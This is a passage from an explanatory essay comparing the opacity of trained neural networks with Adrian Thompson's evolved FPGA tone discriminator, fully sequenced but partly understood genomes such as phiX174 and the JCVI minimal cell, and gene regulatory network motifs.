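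The circuit had to distinguish between two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, which reached it as voltages switching between low and high 1,000 or 10,000 times a second. Its output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input against a clock, a signal that ticks at a fixed rate, or against a capacitor that charges at a known speed, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell passes a signal on within about 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. The cells therefore had to measure times vastly longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

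The search began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one into the chip, played the tones and gave the circuit a score, called its fitness. It then copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49, favouring higher-ranked strings as parents. It usually spliced two parents to make each offspring and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each one.

Each test consisted of ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone. An instrument added up the output voltage over each burst to give a reading *i*, and the computer combined the ten readings:

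fitness = ¹⁄₁₀ × | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz bursts) |

A circuit thus scored well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones, and the absolute value meant that either tone could produce the higher output. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are almost equal. Thompson chose them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero, because otherwise a small bias in the measurements trapped the search at these useless circuits. His earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, failed because evolution works only if very small improvements raise the score. The score did not take into account how the circuit worked inside.

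The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. In 5,000 generations the computer tested about 250,000 circuits, out of roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

### From a constant voltage to a working circuit

The best of the random circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input, but added a ripple too fast for the chip's logic to have produced by switching properly between 0 and 1. By generation 650, the output mostly stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, and by generation 1,100 it did so almost perfectly, although the circuit still copied the 10 kHz tone.

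Progress was uneven. By generation 1,400 the best circuit had lost its neat response to the 1 kHz tone, but its output was now mostly high for that tone and mostly low for the 10 kHz tone. Thompson wrote that the waveforms of generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the 1 kHz tone made the output low instead, and the only remaining fault was rapid glitching at 10 kHz. The output looked perfect at generation 3,500, and the rare unwanted spikes that remained were gone by about generation 4,100. Nothing visible changed after that.

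The waveforms were strange because the cells were not working as logic gates. A gate is physically a strong amplifier made of a few transistors, and its output voltage takes time to settle at one extreme or the other. Digital designers restrict feedback so that every voltage settles before the circuit uses it, usually by making the circuit wait for a clock. This is why a list of switches and wires was enough to simulate the 6502. The evolutionary search had no such restriction, so the circuits it produced could use whatever the amplifiers did while their voltages were between the extremes.

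Designers accept such rules because they cannot otherwise work out what a circuit will do. Thompson describes how they break a system into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. The resulting system is close to what Simon called nearly decomposable. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996) point out in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that artificial evolution can do without many of these simplifications, though doing so has drawbacks. The final circuit was full of feedback loops and had no evident modules. This did not surprise Thompson, because nothing in his encoding favoured modules. Later experimenters have found conditions under which evolved circuits do become modular.

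### Cells with no wire to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path of wires that led to the circuit's output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit. If the circuit did worse, the program restored the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed. It then tried another cell. This is a lesion experiment like those on the 6502, except that the lesions accumulate until any further one would make the circuit do worse.

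Like single lesions, the method could miss small contributions. Some cells in the top-left corner contributed so little that the program could not detect the loss of any one of them, but fixing them all made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to settle these cases by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes each time in case a stray spike appeared. In the end, he was left with 32 cells that he could not fix without harming the circuit.

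Some of these cells had no path of wires through which they could affect the output. Holding the result of one of those in the top-left corner constant had only a small effect, such as occasional unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Doing the same to one cell at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance. No neighbour received that cell's result, and two working signals from elsewhere continued to pass through it. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

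Popular accounts have exaggerated how strange this was. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), for instance, puts the number of working cells at 37 and claims that disabling any one of five disconnected cells stopped the chip from telling the tones apart.

### A circuit that depended on its own piece of silicon

The circuit had no reference for time except the speed of its own components, which varies with temperature. At about 31 °C, it gave a steady high output for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady low output for any tone below 1.6 kHz, so it also classified many tones that had not been used during evolution. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C in which the population had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the frequency limits shifted and the output was no longer perfectly steady for both of the tones the circuit had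 evolved to distinguish.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The fittest circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, but another member of the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The fittest circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. In both cases, the same 1,800 bits produced a slightly different circuit because the silicon was different.

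Newer chips have the same problem. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator into four modern chips of one model, and it ran at four different speeds, between 9.4 and 9.9 million cycles a second. They also evolved an oscillator on one chip and tried it on three others. Two produced no output, and the third produced a different signal. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes evolving another tone discriminator on a modern chip.

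A search on real hardware can even use things outside the hardware. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a circuit that Paul Layzell evolved while trying to produce an oscillator. The circuit acted as a radio receiver, picking up the signal radiated by a nearby computer and passing it to the output instead of generating the required frequency itself. Nobody could have discovered this from the circuit diagram alone, because the signal came from outside the circuit.

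### How the circuit measures a pulse

Layzell and Thompson then spent a long time trying to understand how the tone discriminator worked. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), they warn that an evolved system may have no functional decomposition, meaning a division into parts with separate roles. Many people would call such a division the essence of understanding. When it is missing, they recommend asking narrower questions and list methods for answering them, such as damaging parts, measuring power use, simulating the circuit, rebuilding it from other components and studying its ancestors. They consider some of these methods closer to neuroscience than to electronic engineering.

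They first assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, though they knew this was not quite true. This let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram, which they divided into three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain feedback loops. But an "and" gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input is, and a chain of gates with this kind of property breaks every loop in A and B whenever the circuit's input is high. Both parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and stay in it until the input goes low. Part C is a loop that holds the output steady.

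Thompson and Layzell then sent the circuit single pulses, which it had never had to handle during evolution, and it responded correctly. After a 50-microsecond pulse, as in the 10 kHz tone, the output went high, and after a 500-microsecond one, as in the 1 kHz tone, it went low. The output reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. This was surprising because the circuit had apparently been inactive for all but the first 20 nanoseconds of the pulse, yet its output depended on how long the pulse had lasted.

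The two researchers found this so hard to believe that they checked it in several ways. The chip's power use fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also connected internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while it still worked, and none showed any activity during a pulse. Finally, they built a detector from two of the chip's own cells to check for very brief signals that might be circulating unseen, and it found none.

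The researchers never reproduced the circuit's behaviour in a digital simulation, however they varied the time delays and stray capacitances (the unintended capacity of wires and components to store charge). They also rebuilt the circuit from separate small chips, copying how the FPGA makes its gates and matching the relative delays between them, but that version did not work either.

Thompson and Layzell found their best clue by going back to an ancestor of the circuit, the first in the run to respond to frequency. After each pulse, this ancestor's output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell ignored, so the logic diagrams did not show the change that first made the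 circuit sensitive to frequency.

Part A of the final circuit oscillates in a similar way when a pulse ends. The first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation differ according to the pulse's length, and parts B and C turn the difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to simulate it. This also explained why the disconnected cells mattered. They all lie on or next to the paths that carry signals from A to the other parts. The timing of those signals is critical, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

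The researchers could not explain how the length of the pulse affects the way part A starts to oscillate. Some physical property of the chip must change slowly during the pulse while none of the logic is switching. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate's output lingers between 0 and 1. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging.

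### Answering a question about reliability

An engineer who wanted to use this circuit might not care how it worked, but would want to know whether it would keep working. Feedback circuits of this kind can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour without any outside disturbance. Evolution could easily have produced a circuit that does this, since the tests lasted only seconds.

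Thompson and Layzell could largely answer this question despite the gap in their explanation. All the logic returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, so unusual activity cannot build up over many cycles. They therefore concluded that long-term misbehaviour of this kind was very unlikely. This argument is stronger than a long series of successful tests because it explains why the failure should not occur.

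The reset argument covers only instability in the circuit's own dynamics. The reset clears the logic but not whatever physical property records the length of the pulse, since otherwise the circuit could not work. If that property drifted as the chip aged, the circuit might start to confuse the tones, and nobody could calculate when without knowing what the property was. Ageing and temperature therefore need separate tests. Even so, the example suggests that a system can be partly understood. People who want assurances about a trained network may likewise be able to rule out one kind of failure before they can explain everything else.

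### Configuration bits and network weights

Thompson's 1,800 bits did not fully describe the circuit, because it also depended on physical properties of one chip that the bits do not record. By contrast, a trained network's weights and architecture, together with the rules of arithmetic, determine its output, so its owners can copy it to another computer and expect it to behave almost identically. The computer's designers have already imposed the constraints that Thompson left out, so stray capacitance in a processor should not affect the result of a multiplication.

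The tone discriminator's physical implementation thus remained a mystery, though its analysts got much further with the logic. In a trained network, physical implementation is the one level of Marr's that poses no mystery, and access to the weights largely removes puzzles like the circuit's most famous one. The circuit is good evidence that a search can produce something hard to understand without rewarding obscurity, but we can't learn from it whether people will be able to make sense of billions of weights when the physics is not in question.

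Evolved circuits can also be made less dependent on the physics of a particular chip. Thompson later continued the evolution on five chips under different temperatures and power supplies, and in four out of five cases the circuits became fairly robust. When he and Layzell repeated the experiment under varied conditions and made a clock signal available, the evolved circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly. The simulation also showed many brief signals of a kind that conventional designers avoid. This circuit was closer to a trained network, because it could be described completely but its workings were still unfamiliar.

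Hardware does slightly affect trained networks. Computers usually store a network's numbers to a limited precision and round the results, so the order of a sum can matter. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition is rounded down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. The differences are normally tiny, but if a language model rates two possible next words almost equally, rounding can change which one it picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

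A search can also exploit rounding. Without the function *f* in each artificial neuron, a network of many layers should do no more than a single layer, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to one linear step. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) reports that this is not quite true on a real computer, because rounding is slightly nonlinear. OpenAI used evolution strategies, a search that tries variations of the weights and keeps what scores well, to find weights that amplified this effect enough to solve non-trivial problems. Anyone who analysed such a network with exact arithmetic would conclude that it could not do what it does. Thompson and Layzell faced a very similar problem when their simulation failed, but the rules for rounding are published, so an investigator who suspects rounding can include it in the simulation.

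## Genomes that are fully sequenced and only partly understood

Thompson had every bit of the file that specified his circuit and still could not fully explain it. Biologists who have an organism's complete DNA sequence are in a similar position. One of the shortest genomes belongs to phiX174, a virus that infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). It has 5,386 letters, or about 10,800 bits, and 11 genes. In 1977, it became the first DNA genome to be sequenced in full.

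### One stretch of DNA, two proteins

A cell reads a gene three letters at a time. Each group of three, or codon, stands for one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or marks the end of the protein. DNA has no spaces between codons, so the same letters give a different protein if reading starts one letter later. In phiX174, the whole of gene E lies inside gene D, one letter out of step with it. These are the 22 letters around the place where E begins:

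| Gene | Codons | Amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| D | TAT GGT ACG CTG GAC TTT GTG G… | tyrosine, glycine, threonine, leucine, aspartic acid, phenylalanine, valine |
| E | T ATG GTA CGC TGG ACT TTG TGG | methionine, valine, arginine, tryptophan, threonine, leucine, tryptophan |

ATG codes for methionine and is also the usual start signal. The two proteins do unrelated jobs. Protein D helps assemble the virus's shell, while protein E bursts the bacterium open so new viruses can escape.

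Suppose a copying error turns the second-to-last of these letters from G to A. The last complete codon of D changes from GTG to GTA, which also codes for valine, so protein D stays the same. But E's TGG becomes TAG, which ends the protein after six amino acids, and the virus can no longer burst its host. If the fifth letter changes from G to A instead, D gets aspartic acid in place of glycine, and E gets isoleucine in place of valine. A researcher who made this second change and saw the virus fail could not tell from the failure alone which protein was responsible.

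According to *Origin, Evolution and Stability of Overlapping Genes in Viruses*, overlapping genes give the virus phiX174 about 15 percent more coding capacity than its genome length would otherwise allow. Biologists long took such genes for an oddity of viruses that need to save space. *Three Novel Antisense Overlapping Genes in E. coli O157:H7 EDL933* disputes that explanation and attributes the neglect of overlapping genes in bacteria to a general mindset. Until 2021, the annotation rules of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, which runs a major public sequence database, did not allow two genes at the same place in a bacterial genome. Even with a complete sequence, biologists still have to work out which genes it contains, and their assumptions about what a genome can contain may be wrong.

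### Pulling the genes apart

Programmers refactor a program when they rewrite it to be clearer without changing what it does. In 2005, Chan, Kosuri and Endy tried this on T7, another virus of *E. coli*, to make it easier to study and modify. The natural T7 genome has 39,937 letters and 57 genes for 60 proteins, only 35 of which have a known function, according to *Rewriting the blueprint of life by synthetic genomics and genome engineering*. The researchers listed the elements they thought the virus needed, gave each its own exact stretch of DNA and avoided overlaps. They then replaced roughly the first 11,500 letters of the natural genome with slightly longer redesigned DNA, and the virus still worked.

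Jaschke and colleagues went further with phiX174 in 2012 and separated all its main overlapping genes. *A computational model for bacteriophage ϕX174 gene expression* describes their method. They copied the overlapping genes, placed the copies side by side and altered the start codons of the originals to stop them producing protein. The rebuilt virus was viable but less fit than the natural one. It made more of protein A* and less of proteins B and C. The cause may have been the new gene order, accidental changes to the sequences that control the genes, or both.

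Evolution produced overlaps between these genes that the virus can evidently do without, much as Jacob would have expected, and researchers were able to separate the genes. But even with the complete sequences of both versions, they could not say exactly why one did worse.

### A cell with as few genes as possible

Viruses borrow most of their machinery from the cells they infect. To find out what a cell itself needs, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) started with a synthetic 901-gene version of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and removed as many genes as they could. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* recounts that they first designed a minimal genome from existing knowledge about the genes, but it did not produce a living cell. So they inserted short pieces of DNA at random to break individual genes, and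 recorded which breaks the cell could survive. This lesion method worked much better for building a minimal cell than for explaining a microprocessor.

The result, published in 2016, was JCVI-syn3.0. It has 473 genes, of which 438 code for proteins and 35 for RNA molecules that the cell uses directly. In a rich broth, its population doubles about every three hours, compared with every hour for the natural bacterium. Nearly every gene is necessary for normal growth, but researchers could not assign a specific function to 149 of them. For 79 of these, they could not even identify a broad functional category, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*.

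The number of genes with unknown function has since fallen. JCVI later counted 92 among the 493 genes in JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger version that divides more normally. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, counted 87 genes of unclear function among its 452 protein-coding genes, or about 20 percent, compared with 38 percent in *E. coli*. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, put the share for the original JCVI-syn3.0 at about 15 percent of protein-coding genes, or roughly 65. These counts use different genomes and different standards for "unknown", but ten years of work seem to have more than halved the number.

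Some of that progress came from asking what a cell must be able to do and then looking for the genes that do it. Danchin and Fang (2016) recommended this engineer's approach in *Unknown unknowns*, and Subramanyan and colleagues had earlier found a chip's arithmetic unit in much the same way. Danchin and Fang thought many functions were hard to recognise because evolution creates new functions by recruiting existing structures, which leaves makeshift arrangements that make sense only in light of their history.

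Mushegian and colleagues examined 56 proteins that still had no useful description. They compared the proteins' sequences, and their three-dimensional shapes as predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, with those of known proteins, and found new leads on 16. One is probably a transporter for sugars or for the building blocks of DNA. Biologists had known that the cell takes in such molecules, but not which protein transports them. These leads are predictions based on resemblance, and laboratory tests still have to confirm them. One of the remaining proteins has a part shaped like a cupped palm that resembles nothing in the databases.

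Several of the matches look like enzymes that have lost the amino acids they would need to work, yet the cell grows badly or dies without their genes. One explanation is that inserting DNA into a gene can also disturb its neighbours, so researchers may blame the wrong gene. Earlier experiments found signs of this in or near four of the genes, but it does not account for all of them. Deleting genes can have similar side effects. In an abstract for JCVI's *Minimal Cell Workshop* in October 2026, Fu, Brier and Luthey-Schulten report that shrinking the genome unexpectedly changed the activity of several genes the designers kept, because the deletions removed start signals those genes relied on.

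### Simulating the whole cell

Researchers can now simulate this cell even though they do not know what all its genes do. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) model the complete life cycle of JCVI-syn3A in space and time, including its metabolism, DNA replication, growth and division. Simulating one 105-minute cycle takes six days, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. The average length of the simulated cycles was within two minutes of the real cell's. The model also reproduces several other measurements, such as how long RNA copies of genes last before the cell breaks them down.

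The team repeatedly checked and refined the model against experiments, so the close match in timing is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would be. In the 2022 version, Thornburg and colleagues had to assume that unidentified proteins carry out some chemical reactions, because the cell must carry them out somehow. They took many reaction rates from other bacteria. Of 207 simulated cells, 33 ran out of a molecule they needed to keep breaking down sugar.

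Gurushankar and Grover require an explanation to be a short summary, and a simulation with thousands of reactions is far too long to qualify. But it lets biologists record every part of the simulated system at once, much as Jonas and Kording could with the 6502. Unlike the 6502 simulation, it was built mostly from people's knowledge of what individual parts do, so its success is evidence that much of that knowledge is right.

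### Twelve thousand variants for one trait

The human genome is about half a million times longer than that of phiX174, and biologists cannot remove human genes one by one to see what happens to a person. They mostly rely on natural genetic differences between people. In a genome-wide association study, researchers read many people's DNA at a large number of places where it commonly varies, and check whether people with one variant tend to be, for example, taller than those with another.

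In 2010, a study of more than 180,000 people found 180 regions associated with height. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* points out that these explained only about 10 percent of the variation, although twin studies suggest that genes account for about 80 percent. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) later combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants. Among people of European ancestry, these account for about 40 percent of the variation, which is nearly everything that common variants contribute. In other populations, which made up much less of the data, they account for only about 10 to 20 percent.

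Such results let researchers predict height with a simple sum:

predicted height = *c* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x*₁ is the number of copies of the first variant a person has (0, 1 or 2), and *β*₁ is the average difference in height that goes with each copy. The constant *c* is the predicted height of somebody with no copies of any listed variant. The sum does not show how any variant affects a growing bone. The list is also a poor guide to which genes matter most for growth, because a vital gene will not appear on it if everybody has the same version.

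*A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* notes that most stretches of 100,000 letters in the genome seem to contribute something to height. In 2017, Boyle, Li and Pritchard proposed an explanation called the omnigenic model. Under this model, a fairly small set of core genes acts directly on a trait. But genes influence one another's activity through dense networks, so a variant that alters almost any gene active in the relevant tissue will also slightly alter the activity of the core genes. The genes outside the core, called peripheral genes, are so numerous that their tiny effects add up to most of the inherited variation in the trait.

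One alternative to the omnigenic model, that traits involve many genes because they combine many processes, cannot be the whole explanation. Diabetes, for example, depends on body fat, fats in the blood and the cells that make insulin. In *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, proponents of the omnigenic model tested the alternative on much simpler traits, including the level of urate in the blood, and found that even these involve a huge number of variants. They also found core genes and pathways that stood out from the background, as the model predicts.

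*Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports critics' objections that the omnigenic model oversimplifies complex traits and should not lead researchers to look only for core genes. It is also unclear what it means to call a single variant a cause when its effect is too small for current laboratory tests to detect.

If the model is right, it has mixed implications for opacity. Each peripheral link is weak, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, but together the links have more effect than the core genes. Trying to explain why one person is taller than another by describing what each variant does would then be hopeless. Yet a biologist who wants to know how bones grow might learn most of it from the core genes and could treat the rest as background.

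### What sequence models predict

More than 98 percent of observed human genetic variation lies outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. Much of this DNA has no known function, but some of it controls when and where genes are active, and there is no simple table, like the one for codons, for looking up what a change there will do. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to predict the effects of such changes. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these networks, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome. It takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts the results of 5,930 kinds of laboratory measurement on human cells and tissues, such as how active each gene is and which proteins attach to the DNA.

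AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what a variant does. In one test, the models predicted whether variants raise or lower a gene's activity. At a threshold where 90 percent of its predictions were correct, AlphaGenome made a prediction for 41 percent of the known variants, compared with 19 percent for an earlier model, Borzoi.

Predictions like these can partly explain how a mutation acts. In certain leukaemias, a mutation that adds two letters to the DNA makes a nearby gene, *TAL1*, too active. AlphaGenome correctly predicted this increase in activity. Avsec and colleagues then changed the surrounding letters one at a time in the computer and repeated the prediction after each change. The results pointed to a new attachment site for MYB, a protein that can switch genes on. Laboratory researchers had already found this mechanism. The results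 also pointed to a second short sequence that matters only when the mutation is present and whose function is still unknown.

The method can thus recover a known mechanism and suggest new ones, taking less than a second per prediction. However, it directly explains the network's prediction, and only an experiment can show that a cell works the same way. AlphaGenome is also a trained network whose weights nobody has explained, so using it replaces part of the problem of understanding the genome with the problem of understanding the network.

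The model's predictions are less reliable for control sequences more than 100,000 letters from the gene they affect, and for differences between tissues. Its developers had not yet tested it on the complete genomes of individual people, where such models are known to perform poorly. They do not expect it to predict traits like height directly, because these also depend on development and environment.

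### The interpreter that is not in the file

A genome does nothing unless a cell reads it, using molecular machines that copy genes into RNA and build proteins from the copies. The genome includes the genes for these machines, but a cell needs working machines to make new ones. The machines also differ between species. In *E. coli*, the codon TGA ends a protein, while in *Mycoplasma* it codes for tryptophan. A researcher who had only the sequence of a *Mycoplasma* gene and assumed the usual code would predict the wrong protein.

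The minimal cell's genome also needed a living cell to read it. JCVI could synthesize the DNA from chemicals, but nothing would grow until it transplanted that DNA into a living cell of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*. Nobody really knows how a transplanted genome takes over. In another abstract for the JCVI workshop, Wagner and colleagues list basic open questions about this "boot-up" phase, including how the recipient cell's machinery starts to read the new DNA and whether events follow a fixed order or depend largely on chance. Jittasevi and colleagues add that transplants into this host work for only a handful of donor species, and work less well the more distantly related the donor is.

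A neural network has no such missing piece, because its weights come with the program that runs them, which people wrote and can read. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with scientists who know every letter of someone's DNA but cannot predict that person's conduct. Those scientists struggle partly because they cannot run the genome. To see what it does, they would need an egg cell, a womb and years of experience in a particular environment. Engineers can run a network on any input within seconds, but they still lack an explanation of why it gives the answer it does. A better comparison for that problem is with questions that remain open even when biologists have the cell at hand, such as what the remaining 65 or so unexplained genes of JCVI-syn3.0 are for.

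### Traces of arms races

Evolution is only partly a non-adversarial optimization. Natural selection has never favoured organisms for being hard for biologists to understand, but it does favour them for defeating one another. Viruses attack cells, cells evolve defences, and viruses evolve ways around them. Some pieces of DNA behave as parasites within a genome, making extra copies of themselves whether or not this helps the organism. Recognisable remains of such DNA make up nearly half of the human genome.

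The minimal cell also has traces of these conflicts, although it lives in a broth without parasites. Many bacteria have pairs of genes in which one makes a stable toxin and the other a short-lived antidote. If a daughter cell does not inherit the pair, the antidote soon runs out, and the toxin kills the cell or stops it from dividing. Some of these pairs also protect bacteria against viruses. Of the 16 proteins for which Mushegian and colleagues found leads, six resemble toxins, antidotes or other parts of bacterial immune systems.

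Some toxin and antidote genes now seem to have other functions. The designers of JCVI-syn3.0 removed one toxin gene, which should have made its antidote unnecessary, but the cell still grows poorly without the antidote, so that protein probably has a second function. Another protein in the group resembles a toxin that has lost its activity, yet the cell dies without it. Identifying such a gene by its relatives reveals its past function, which may mislead an investigator about what it does now.

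Arms races therefore explain some of genomes' opacity, and to that extent genomes are a poor model for networks. In ordinary training, every weight changes to reduce the same loss, and no group of weights can spread copies of itself at the expense of the rest. But the other ten proteins on the list are mostly membrane components, transporters and relatives of ordinary enzymes. They have no obvious connection to any conflict, and they went unexplained for just as long.

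## Gene regulatory networks

A biologist who knew what every gene's protein does would still not know which cells make each protein, or when. A nerve cell and a liver cell in the same body have nearly the same DNA but use different parts of it. Proteins called transcription factors do much of the controlling by switching genes on and off. Genes also code for these proteins, so genes control one another and form a regulatory network.

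A transcription factor binds to a short DNA sequence, often in a gene's promoter. The promoter is the stretch at the start of the gene where the machinery that copies it into RNA has to attach. Transcription factors called activators help this machinery start, and those called repressors obstruct it. Many transcription factors work only when a certain small molecule is bound to them, or only when it is not, so conditions around the cell can change which genes are active. *E. coli*, for example, makes large amounts of the proteins for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose, a better fuel, is scarce. The bacterium has about 300 transcription factors for some 4,500 genes, and one of them, CRP, directly controls about 400 genes.

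### A circuit that ignores brief signals

In one common arrangement of three genes, a signal activates protein X, which switches on the gene for protein Y. A third gene, Z, is active only when both proteins are present, a rule called an AND gate. As *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* explains, X controls Z by two routes, one direct and one through Y. Biologists call this a coherent feed-forward loop because both routes push Z in the same direction.

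While the signal lasts, the cell makes Y at a constant rate β and loses a fraction α of it every minute, so the amount *y* changes at the rate

d*y*/d*t* = β − α*y*

If the cell starts with no Y, the amount rises quickly at first and then levels off at β/α:

*y*(*t*) = (β/α)(1 − e⁻ᵅᵗ)

Z switches on when *y* reaches a threshold *K*, which happens after a delay of

*T* = (1/α) ln[1 / (1 − α*K*/β)]

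If Y has a half-life of 30 minutes (α is about 0.023 per minute) and the threshold is half of Y's maximum, the delay is 30 minutes. A 10-minute signal brings Y to only 21 percent of its maximum, so Z never switches on. A two-hour signal switches Z on after 30 minutes and keeps it on for the remaining 90. When the signal ends, X stops working almost at once and Z switches off, although much of Y remains. The circuit therefore delays its response to the start of a signal but not to the end.

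*Description of chemical systems by means of response functions* identifies the circuit's biological advantage as keeping the cell from responding immediately to a signal that fluctuates quickly. *Detection of persistent signals and its relation to coherent feed-forward loops* (Chou, 2018) relates the coherent feed-forward loop to the log-likelihood ratio, a statistic for deciding whether a signal is persistent or brief.

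This explanation also predicts, for instance, that raising the threshold to three-quarters of the maximum would double the delay to an hour. But nobody could make such predictions from the wiring alone, because the same three genes with the same connections would do nearly the opposite if Z needed only one of the two proteins. Z would then switch on at once and stay on for another 30 minutes after a long signal ended.

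*Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* makes this objection using small simulated circuits, for which researchers can list every possible combination of wiring and logic. *Engineering prokaryotic gene circuits* describes an experiment that showed the same problem in real circuits. Researchers connected a few repressors in many different ways inside bacteria. Some networks with the same wiring behaved very differently, and some with different wiring behaved alike. A familiar wiring pattern gives investigators a good first guess at what a circuit does, but they still have to measure its gates and thresholds.

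### Alon's motifs and Wentworth's argument

The systems biologist Uri Alon wrote a textbook, *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, about patterns like the feed-forward loop. He calls a pattern a network motif if it occurs much more often in a real network than in random ones. One of his maps of *E. coli* has 424 nodes and 519 links. If the links were random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of returning to its starting node, so the map should contain about one gene that regulates itself. But self-regulation is common. Isalan, Lemerle and colleagues, in *Evolvability and hierarchy in rewired bacterial gene networks* (2008), note that about two-thirds of the 22 regulators they studied act on their own genes. Feed-forward loops account for about 30 percent of three-gene interactions in such networks, according to *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological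 network motifs*.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses Alon's book to argue that biology is much easier to understand than its reputation suggests. He once heard a biologist describe showing an artificially evolved circuit to an electrical engineer, who refused to analyse it because nobody had designed it for people to understand. Wentworth used to think that trying to understand organisms and neural networks was hopeless for the same reason, but the book changed his mind.

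He argues that a few motifs recur throughout the network. If so, biologists can compile the kind of parts library that Subramanyan and colleagues needed to make sense of a chip. He also argues that cells are so noisy that only a few designs can do certain jobs reliably, and that people can understand those designs.

One of Alon's examples concerns receptors, which detect a signal outside the cell and switch on a messenger protein inside. The number of receptors, *R*, varies by chance. Suppose the receptors switch messengers on at a rate *aR*, where *a* depends on the signal, and something else switches them off at a rate *d*. The fraction of messengers that are on settles at

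*aR* / (*aR* + *d*)

If the two rates are equal, this is 50 percent. With 20 percent more receptors, it rises to about 55 percent, although the signal has not changed. But if the receptors also switch the messengers off, at a rate *dR*, the fraction becomes

*aR* / (*aR* + *dR*) = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

and the number of receptors no longer matters. A receptor that undoes its own work seems wasteful until the investigator asks how the cell copes with a varying number of receptors.

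A textbook collects the mechanisms biologists have managed to explain, so it may leave out those that are hardest to understand. Even the map of *E. coli* shows only the links they have detected, and they may have missed more of the complicated ones. Wentworth replies that every unfinished science has unexplained cases, which researchers may just not have reached yet. He accepts that serious but failed attempts to understand a particular system are evidence that it is opaque. That seems right, so the textbook alone cannot show whether evolved systems are opaque. Networks that contain motifs can also still be tangled, because their parts can depend on one another in complicated ways without being connected at random.

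The argument from noise is also weaker for trained networks, because computer arithmetic has almost no noise. Trained networks do contain motifs, though. Olah compares a circuit for recognising dog heads in a vision network to the genetic "toggle switch", in which two genes repress each other.

### The network that builds a sea urchin's gut

Some of the strongest evidence for Wentworth's view comes from the purple sea urchin. Several laboratories worked for more than thirty years on the genes that direct cells in its early embryo to form the gut, skeleton, muscles and immune system. They blocked genes, recorded which other genes became more or less active, and tested the control sequences in the DNA. The current map of this network has 55 genes, and *Developmental gene regulatory network connections predicted by machine learning from gene expression* notes that experimental evidence supports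 every link.

*From Genes to Gonads*, a 2026 review, describes a circuit in which a repressor called HesC keeps the skeleton-building programme off. In the micromeres, a group of small cells at the bottom of the embryo, a second repressor called Pmar1 shuts down HesC, which releases the programme. If this account is right, producing Pmar1 throughout the embryo should push all of it towards the micromeres' fate. When researchers did this, the whole embryo turned into mesenchyme, the loose tissue that the micromeres' descendants normally form.

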